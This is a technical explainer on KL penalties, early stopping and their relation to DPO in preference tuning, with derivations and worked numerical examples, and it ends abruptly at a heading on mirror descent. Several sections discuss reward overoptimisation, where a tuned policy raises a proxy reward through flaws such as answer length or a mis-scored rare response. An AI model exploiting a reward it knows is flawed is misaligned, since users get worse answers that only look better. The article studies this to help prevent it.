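# KL penalties and early stopping in preference tuning, and their relation to DPO

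## What is being limited when a language model is tuned on preferences?

In preference tuning, developers collect people's judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then adjust a language model to produce responses of the preferred kind more often. It usually comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from demonstrations of good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

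Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y, and researchers call this distribution the policy. Tuning shifts those probabilities away from those of a frozen starting model, the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. If the shift is too small, training makes little use of the human judgements, but a large shift can make the model worse because the score that training maximises is only an estimate of what people want. Developers commonly limit the shift in two ways. A KL penalty subtracts from the score an amount that grows as the model's output probabilities depart from those of the reference policy. Early stopping ends training before the model's parameters, or weights, have moved far.

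### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using the pipeline that later work treats as standard. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of responses. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to score any response with a single number. OpenAI then trained the fine-tuned model, called the policy, with reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) changed the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

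Getting from comparisons to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / (exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores split the vote evenly. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that only differences matter: adding the same constant to every score leaves each prediction unchanged. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing until there is another response to the same prompt to set beside it.

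The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the comparisons, where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. This raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using a classification loss derived from the KL-penalised objective below. DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

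### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward model's score stands in for one. Researchers call that score the proxy reward, and the quality it should track the gold reward. The two differ partly because people disagree about which answer is better. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models also generalise imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs on labellers whose judgements were not used in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. In addition, most of the comparisons involved responses written by the supervised models, so the reward model's score for a response unlike those is an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high scores whether or not they rest on evidence.

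Gold reward is expensive to measure with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Experimenters can then measure both the gold and proxy scores at any point in a run. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

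Such experiments expose overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. An overoptimised policy, as Lambert explains, has really improved at earning the proxy reward, and the problem is that this reward is a flawed measure. Testing on new prompts will not reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers.

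Reward can rise for a poor reason, such as answers getting longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between long answers to open questions. The mean answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). When they grouped answers from before and after tuning into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin, only 2% of the total reward gain remained, and the other 98% came from the shift to longer answers. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of test comparisons, where guessing gets 50%, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so PPO could raise the reward by making answers longer.

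Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score based only on length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untuned model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the learned reward. The judges were language models and, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, may have favoured length. So the experiment identifies where the proxy reward came from but doesn't show whether human readers would have preferred the longer answers. Length accounted for less of the reward gain on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where 53% of the gain remained when answers were compared within length bins, though the answers there were already close to the length limit before tuning.

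### KL divergence and the penalised objective

To limit how far a policy moves, one needs a measure of distance between policies. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference compares how probable each response is under the two models. It is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

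Suppose that a prompt has just two possible responses, and that the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Tuning moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats.

Nearly all of the divergence comes from the response that used to be rare. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π_ref‖π) ≈ 0.64 nats, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the geometric sense. KL(π‖π_ref), often called the reverse KL, is large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces. It penalises dropped responses much less. If the reference policy divides its probability evenly between two responses and the tuned policy drops one of them, the reverse KL is only log 2, or 0.69 nats. The same omission makes KL(π_ref‖π) infinite, because the reference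 policy still gives probability to a response that the tuned policy never produces.

RLHF uses KL(π‖π_ref). The sum over all possible responses is far too long to compute, but an estimate is cheap: sample responses from the policy during training, and average log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The objective that training maximises is then

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β is a price in units of reward per nat. At β = 0.1, the move in the example above costs 0.16 of reward, and it pays only if it raises the average reward by more than that. A small β lets the policy move further. The exact optimum is a reweighted version of the reference policy, known as the tilted policy.

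Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to PPO "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety in the policy's answers, which might otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring one. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 include such a penalty.

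The KL penalty limits how far the output probabilities move, but the weights may change by any amount so long as the outputs stay close. It penalises a change in the outputs whether or not the change is an improvement. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty coefficient on WebGPT, and the mean answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but length still accounted for about 85% of the remaining reward gain. On a set of synthetic dialogues, the stronger penalty did not shorten answers (97 tokens, against 94 with the weaker one). In these runs, the larger coefficient reduced the reward gain without making more of it come from better answers.

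### Early stopping and its signals

Early stopping means ending training before the training objective has converged, or going back to a copy of the model saved before then (a checkpoint). It adds no term to the objective, so if the objective is the proxy reward alone, every update still pushes towards more of that reward. Early stopping directly limits the number of updates, which in turn limits how far the weights move from their starting values. Limiting how far the weights move is called parameter-space regularisation.

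The crudest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. Lambert reports that the most common practice with reward models is to train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much the model has changed in a particular run, since the same number of steps changes a model more at a higher learning rate.

Using a held-out score to decide when to stop training bases the decision on results, provided that it is the right score. During supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, while reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with further passes. They trained for 16 passes and chose the final model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. If they had used the loss instead, they would have stopped much sooner and ended with a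 model that people liked less.

That choice is not available in the reinforcement-learning stage, where the reward model supplies the training signal and its score can keep rising after quality starts to fall. A second reward model can serve as a check instead. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. This safeguard is partial, since two reward models trained on the same kind of labels may share the same mistakes. If both favour long answers, for example, their scores will rise together.

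The remaining option is to measure KL(π‖π_ref) during training and stop when it reaches a threshold. The divergence can serve as a measure of training progress because it rose steadily throughout Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. The penalised objective includes the same quantity, but here it only determines when training ends and does not affect the direction of the updates.

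Aouad and colleagues describe a preset KL budget as the consensus method for preventing overoptimisation, and they ask how large it should be for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, where rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would then justify about 2.3 additional nats, a small increase given the cost of the extra labels.

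A KL threshold that suits one training method may be wrong for another. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues found that both optimisation and overoptimisation occurred at far lower KL with this method than with reinforcement learning. They also caution that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either the reward model's score or the gold-standard reward it is trained to predict, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

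### A prompt with three responses

A miniature example makes it possible to compare the two methods by hand. Take one prompt with only three possible responses.

| Response | π_ref(y given x) | Proxy reward | What people would think of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | ordinary |
| B | 0.0999 | 1 | good, the best of the three |
| C | 0.0001 | 3 | the worst of the three |

C's score comes from an error in the reward model. For instance, C might repeat a rare token that happens to raise the score, which Lambert lists among the known failures. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rewards imply that people would choose C over B 88% of the time, but they would actually choose B.

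Data collection could easily fail to correct such an error, because the reference policy produces C only once in 10,000 attempts. Even if labellers had ranked nine sampled responses to this prompt, C would have been among them in less than one in a thousand rankings, so the reward model has probably never been trained on a human judgement of C. Before tuning, the policy's average proxy reward on the prompt is 0.1002, of which C contributes 0.0003.

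## Which policy does a KL penalty aim for?

For each prompt, the KL-penalised objective has a single best policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This formula lets us distinguish two ways tuning can go wrong: training may fall short of the optimum, or the optimum may itself be a poor policy.

### Deriving the tilted policy

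Fix a prompt x. The objective for that prompt is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Both sums weight their terms by π(y|x), so they combine into one. Writing r as β·log exp(r/β) then brings the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets do not sum to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

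Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) turns them into a probability distribution, the tilted policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The bracket therefore equals Z(x)·π*(y|x). Substituting this, and taking the constant log Z(x) out of the sum, gives

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z(x) does not depend on π, and KL(π‖π*) is positive unless π = π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises J. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, requiring only that Z be finite. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*). The penalty itself is a different divergence, measured from π_ref.

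Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, but it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / β ).

The optimal policy depends only on differences between rewards, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Solving the formula for r instead of π* is the first step in deriving DPO. The quantity β·log Z(x) is the highest value the objective can take on the prompt. When β is very large, this value is close to the reference policy's average reward, and as β shrinks, it rises towards the highest reward of any response the reference policy can produce.

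A very large β makes every factor exp(r/β) close to 1, so the policy stays close to π_ref. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref.

A response with π_ref(y|x) = 0 stays at zero however high its reward, because the optimal policy multiplies its reference probability by a finite factor. Any policy that gave it some probability would incur an infinite penalty. Language models compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every response remains possible, though training will never sample one whose probability is small enough. Similarly, a bad response keeps some probability if the reference policy gives it any. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where an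 answer is simply right or wrong. The natural goal there is the reference policy restricted to right answers, but the KL-penalised optimum leaves some probability on wrong ones at every positive β.

### The three responses at different values of β

Applying the formula to responses A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 3, gives these optimal policies:

| β | A (ordinary) | B (best) | C (worst) | Average proxy reward | KL in nats |
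|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.900 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.231 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.536 | 0.440 | 0.024 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.33 | 0.232 | 0.536 | 0.232 | 1.23 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.241 | 0.719 | 2.40 | 6.48 |

At β = 1 the penalty works as intended. B becomes more than twice as likely, and C remains rare even though its probability grows seventeenfold. At β = 0.25 the policy gives C, the worst response, 72% of the time, while the policy's average proxy reward is ten times higher than at β = 1.

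The reference policy makes A 9,000 times as likely as C, and the tilt multiplies C's odds against A by exp(3/β). The two are equally likely when exp(3/β) = 9000, which gives β = 3/ln(9000), or about 0.33. B's probability peaks at 55% slightly above that point, at β ≈ 0.36. Lowering β further reduces B's probability because C gains more than A loses.

Every row of the table is a perfect solution to the training problem, yet quality as judged by people rises and then falls as β decreases. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without any failure of optimisation. The change is also abrupt. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises C to only 2.4%, but halving it again raises C to 72%.

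### The tilt as Bayesian inference

The tilted policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. A real model may be unable to represent this posterior exactly, so training moves the model toward the closest policy it can represent, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

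Differences between rewards learned from comparisons can be read as log-odds, although the rewards themselves are not log-probabilities of an event. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 3 means that people would choose C over A with odds of about 20 to 1. At β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies the prior odds by exactly that factor, so C goes from being 1/9,000 as likely as A to about 1/450 as likely. At β = 0.25, it raises the factor to the fourth power, about 163,000, as if four independent judgements had all favoured C, when there was only one and it was wrong. Using a small β therefore means treating the proxy reward as much stronger evidence than it is.

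Developers often rescale rewards before training, which changes what a given β means, so β should not necessarily be 1. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence describes training at convergence and only suggests how runs behave in practice.

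Korbak and colleagues mainly aim to explain why the penalty is needed even with a flawless reward. Without it, the policy would collapse to a single response, and a model that can write only one response is a poor language model, however good that response is. They observe that some methods that minimise a divergence work well without using reinforcement learning, and they attribute RLHF's success to the divergence.

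### When the optimum has little diversity

The KL penalty may preserve less variety than it is credited with. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, the KL-penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But a positive probability can be too small to matter. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, C has more than 99.999% of the probability, although both other responses still have positive probability.

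GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings the optimum itself concentrates on a single kind of answer. They reason from the ratio formula above, in which the odds between two answers grow exponentially with the gap in their rewards. At a coefficient of 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularisation, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so one of two answers with nearly equal rewards becomes rare.

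When two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy keeps the odds between them that the reference policy gave, because the factor exp((r₁ − r₂)/β) equals 1. If π_ref makes one answer 99 times as likely as the other, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 for every β, so lowering β does not make the rare answer more likely relative to the common one. The reference policy's preference persists because subtracting KL(π‖π_ref) is the same as adding two terms: the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, and the average of log π_ref(y|x) over its responses. The entropy term favours an even spread, but the second term favours responses that were already likely under the reference policy.

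To remedy this, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Two responses are equally likely at the optimum when the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the logarithm of their odds under the reference policy. In the 99-to-1 case with β = 0.1, that is a bonus of 0.46. Their method gives good but rare responses such a bonus, calculated relative to a good response that is likely under the reference policy. They report greater diversity without loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method depends on the reward correctly identifying good responses. Applied to C, it would raise the probability of a response that is already too likely.

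A competing explanation attributes lost variety to the training process rather than the target policy. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that as β goes to zero in tasks with right and wrong answers, the target approaches the reference policy restricted to right answers, which may be quite varied. But the training gradient becomes almost entirely the reward term, and the policy can settle on a few right answers and lose the others. Both explanations can be true. Perfect optimisation would not help where a good answer was rare under π_ref, and an imperfect optimiser may lose even a common one.

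### How the penalty acts during training

A training run never computes π*. It samples responses from the current policy and gives each one the score

r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

A policy-gradient method such as PPO compares each response's score with a baseline, an estimate of the expected score for that prompt. It makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable.

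At the start, π equals π_ref, so the log-ratio is zero and each score equals the reward. In the three-response example, the scores are 0, 1 and 3, and the baseline, which is the policy's average score, is 0.10. Training then makes A less probable and B and C more probable. At the optimum for β = 1, B is 2.3 times as probable as it was at the start, so its log-ratio is 0.84 and its score has fallen from 1 to 0.16. A is less probable, so its log-ratio is negative and its score has risen from 0 to 0.16. C's score is 3 − 2.84, which is also 0.16. All three scores now equal the baseline, β·log Z(x), so nothing pushes the policy in any direction.

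*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the tilted policy for any prompt by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. This requires r − β·log(π/π_ref) to be the same for every response to that prompt.

If the policy overshoots, the push changes sign. If B reached a probability of 0.5 at β = 1, its log-ratio would be 1.61 and its score −0.61, which is below the average, so the next updates would make B less likely despite its above-average reward. The penalty therefore acts as a restoring force on each prompt separately. Once the log-ratios on one prompt match the rewards there, the push on that prompt vanishes, while the policy keeps learning on prompts where it still has something to gain. The separation is imperfect because all prompts share the same weights, so an update made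 for one can disturb another, and the restoring force then has to correct it. It can correct only what the run samples, so a change in a very rare response may go uncorrected for a long time.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested how close training comes to the optimal policy, using a model of 124 million parameters that continued passages from books. The reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. They estimated the optimal reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policy earned significantly less reward than the optimal policy with the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at large KL because reweighting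 there needs too many samples.

### Computing the penalty token by token

A model writes a response one token at a time, and the response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio is therefore a sum:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t|x,y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x,y_<t) ),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The code in Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, follows this directly: it runs each sampled response through both models, looks up the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually occurred, subtracts and adds up. Small changes accumulate. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token response 1% more likely, the log-ratio comes to 2 nats.

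The log-ratio of a single sample is a noisy estimate of the KL divergence, and practitioners also use two alternatives. With δ = π_ref/π for the sampled token or response, the estimators are

k1 = −log δ, k2 = ½(log δ)², k3 = δ − 1 − log δ.

In the earlier two-response example, where tuning moves the policy's probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.5 and 0.5, k1 gives −0.68 and 3.91, which average to the true 1.61 nats. k3 gives 0.30 and 2.93, which have the same average but less spread, and k3 is never negative. The k2 values average 3.94, which is far too high. If the aim were to measure the divergence, k3 would be the natural choice.

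Training requires the gradient of the divergence, however, and an accurate estimate of the divergence can have an inaccurate gradient. The gradient's accuracy depends largely on where the estimate is used. In RLHF, PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, instead adds the k3 estimator to the loss and differentiates it.

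*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected gradients of KL penalties for samples from the current policy. Subtracting k1, the log-ratio of the current policy to the reference, from the reward gives the correct gradient. Putting k2, half the squared log-ratio, in the loss also gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself, because differentiating k2 multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by the log-ratio. When k1 is put in the loss instead, the reference policy drops out on differentiation. The remaining gradient is zero on average, so the term adds noise without keeping the policy near the reference.

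With k3 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 − π_ref/π instead of log(π/π_ref). The two are nearly equal while the policies are close. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, the correct multiplier is 6.9, but k3's is just under 1, its upper limit. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies the resulting gradient as that of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the other direction, which only weakly penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

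This difference is large in the three-response example. Suppose each response is a single token and β = 1. The k3 term's gradient balances the reward's when r + β·π_ref/π is the same for all three responses, which happens at probabilities of about 30% for A, 5% for B and 65% for C. With the correct penalty and the same β, the probability of C is 0.2%.

Experiments show less dramatic effects. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using a program that checked the answers to assign the reward. They compared k1 and k3 in both positions.

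| Estimator | Position | Expected gradient | Training in the runs of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | correct | stable |
| k1 | loss | zero | unstable |
| k2 | loss | correct | not tested |
| k3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| k3 | loss | that of KL(π_ref‖π) | stable |

A plausible reason for the collapse with k3 in the reward is that k3 is positive whether a response has become more or less likely. Subtracting it therefore lowers the score of a response that is already becoming less likely, which reduces its probability further. Training with a biased gradient can still be stable, as it is with k3 in the loss, but Shah and colleagues found that the settings with a correct gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

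Liu and colleagues saw no such instability with k1 in the loss. Their runs, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and β = 0.5, were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty. The results are compatible, because added noise can harm some runs and not others. They also found that k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did. Both studies used tasks whose answers a program could verify, so they don't show how much the choice of estimator matters when the reward is a learned model with errors like the one that favours C. The gradients are also correct only for samples from the current policy. Many systems reuse samples from a slightly older policy, and the estimates then need reweighting.

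### Adjusting β to hold a target KL

A fixed β does not fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary. At each step t they computed the relative error and limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2:

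e_t = clip( (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 ),

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1·e_t).

If the target KL is 6 nats and the policy's KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes about 35 steps to double. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment, but kept β fixed at 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

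The controller changes how a developer picks the tilted policy, but the developer can still pick a bad one. On the three-response prompt, a divergence of 6 nats corresponds to β ≈ 0.26, where C has 67% of the probability. The target also applies to the average divergence over all prompts, so a run can meet it exactly while the divergence on a few prompts is far higher.

An adaptive β adjusts slowly, so the correction can also come too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) includes a PPO run with an adaptive controller that started at β = 0.05. The policy moved far from the reference, the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. According to Lambert, developers who still use a penalty have mostly gone back to a small, fixed β.

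## What does early stopping limit, and when does it give the same policy?

The tilted policy doesn't depend on the algorithm used to find it, but an early-stopped policy is wherever training had reached, so it depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and even how the network represents its probabilities. The easiest case to analyse is gradient descent on a quadratic loss, where stopping early has almost the same effect as penalising the weights' distance from their starting values.

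### Early stopping as an L2 penalty

Along any one direction in the space of weights, a quadratic loss has the form ½λ(w − w*)². Here w* is the minimum and λ is the curvature, which is large where the loss rises steeply on either side of the minimum. A gradient step of size ε closes a fraction ελ of the remaining gap, so t steps leave (1 − ελ)^t of it. The weights have then covered the fraction

1 − (1 − ελ)^t

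of the distance to the minimum.

The alternative is to add an L2 penalty, ½α times the squared distance from the starting weights w₀, and train to convergence. (Ordinary weight decay instead pulls the weights towards zero.) At the new minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty sum to zero, λ(w − w*) + α(w − w₀) = 0, so the weights have moved a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the way from w₀ to w*.

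When the curvature is small, the first fraction is close to εtλ and the second to λ/α. They match if α = 1/(εt), so longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. With ε = 0.01 and t = 100, the matching penalty is α = 1:

| Curvature λ | Covered after 100 steps | Covered with the L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |

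Both methods let the weights move most of the way in steep directions and hardly at all in flat ones. They differ most in moderately steep directions, where early stopping moves the weights up to 30% farther.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) works out how much this difference matters in linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic. It compares the expected squared error of the fitted coefficients in the limit of very small steps. With the penalty matched to training time as above, the error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of the L2 penalty, for any true coefficients and any stopping time. If each method uses its own best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22 on average over randomly drawn coefficients. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest errors of the two methods differed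 by less than 0.4%.

Ali and colleagues also prove that the result of every gradient descent step is the exact solution of a penalised regression whose penalty varies with direction. Along a direction of curvature λ, the penalty's weight is λ/((1 − ελ)^(−t) − 1). In the example above, the weight is 0.995 at λ = 0.01, 0.58 at λ = 1 and 0.0003 at λ = 10. Early stopping therefore acts like an L2 penalty whose weight falls towards zero in the steepest directions.

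For a large language model this is only an analogy, because the curvature changes as the weights move and the average reward is not a concave function of the weights. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the average reward is not concave even for a policy with one prompt and a separate adjustable number for each response. Ali and colleagues leave even logistic regression, a much simpler problem, to later work.

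The effect of early stopping also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. A weight with consistently small gradients can then move about as fast as one with large gradients, so training no longer moves along steep directions before flat ones. Early stopping still limits total movement. An Adam step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of one millionth will move almost no weight by more than 0.001. This limit is closer to a cap on the largest change in any single weight than to a penalty on the sum of squared changes.

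### From weights to output probabilities

Early stopping and L2 penalties are forms of parameter-space regularisation, whereas a KL penalty, which acts on the output probabilities, is distribution-space regularisation. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the resulting divergence satisfies

KL ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ over responses drawn from the policy. F is large in directions where a small change in the weights alters the log-probabilities of typical responses.

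The formula comes from expanding the KL divergence around Δθ = 0. The divergence is zero there and never negative, so it has no linear term, and the leading term is quadratic, with half the second derivative as its coefficient. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) differentiates the divergence twice and obtains F. The formula holds for both directions of the divergence, which differ only when Δθ is larger.

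The three-response example shows how much the entries of F can vary within one small policy. Suppose the policy's only weights are the logits θ_a, one for each response, which the softmax function turns into probabilities: π(a) = exp(θ_a) / Σ_b exp(θ_b). The diagonal entry of F for each logit is then π(a)(1 − π(a)), which is 0.0899 for B and 0.0001 for C.

| Change in weights | KL from the formula | Exact KL | New probability |
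|---|---|---|---|
| B's logit + 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00047 | B: 0.109 |
| C's logit + 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | C: 0.00011 |
| C's logit + 9.1 | 0.004 | 3.66 | C: 0.47 |

The first two changes move the weights the same distance, but the first produces about 900 times the KL. In the last row, raising C's logit by 9.1 makes C about as likely as A and produces a KL of 3.66 nats. The formula understates this KL by a factor of nearly 900 because it uses C's initial probability throughout, so F is a poor guide to the KL when a rare response becomes common.

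Another advantage of KL is that it doesn't depend on how the model is parameterised. Suppose a network stores B's logit as ten times a weight u, instead of storing it directly. Raising the logit by 1 then takes a change of only 0.1 in u, so the distance in weights is a tenth as large, but the KL is still 0.073 nats. The parameterisation also affects gradient descent. The gradient with respect to u is ten times as large, and each unit of u moves the logit ten times as far, so a step at the same learning rate moves the logit 100 times as far. A limit of 100 steps therefore restricts the two networks very differently, even if they began with identical outputs.

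A limit on the weights still limits KL to some extent. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, for policies whose logits are linear in the weights, the KL is at most D²/8 times the squared distance the weights move, where D is the greatest distance between the features of two responses to the same prompt. For the three logits above, D² = 2, so changing one logit by 1 produces a KL of at most 0.25 nats. The actual KL is 0.073 nats for B and 0.0001 for C, so the bound is loose. A small KL, however, does not limit how far C's logit has moved while C remains rare. In a deep network, the relation between weights and logits changes during training, so no fixed constant of this kind is available.

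The two limits also differ in where they apply. A run measures KL on its training prompts, so the penalty does not directly restrain the policy's answers to other prompts. A limit on the weights applies to the whole network, but it does not distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't. *RL's Razor* (2025) studied how models lose old skills while learning new ones, and found that how much skill they lost depended on the KL from the starting model, even though that KL was measured only on the new task. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96 for this relation. The result covers toy models and moderately sized language models, and *RL's Razor* offers no mechanism for it, but it suggests that KL measured on training prompts can be informative about behaviour elsewhere.

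### Mirror descent: exact agreement

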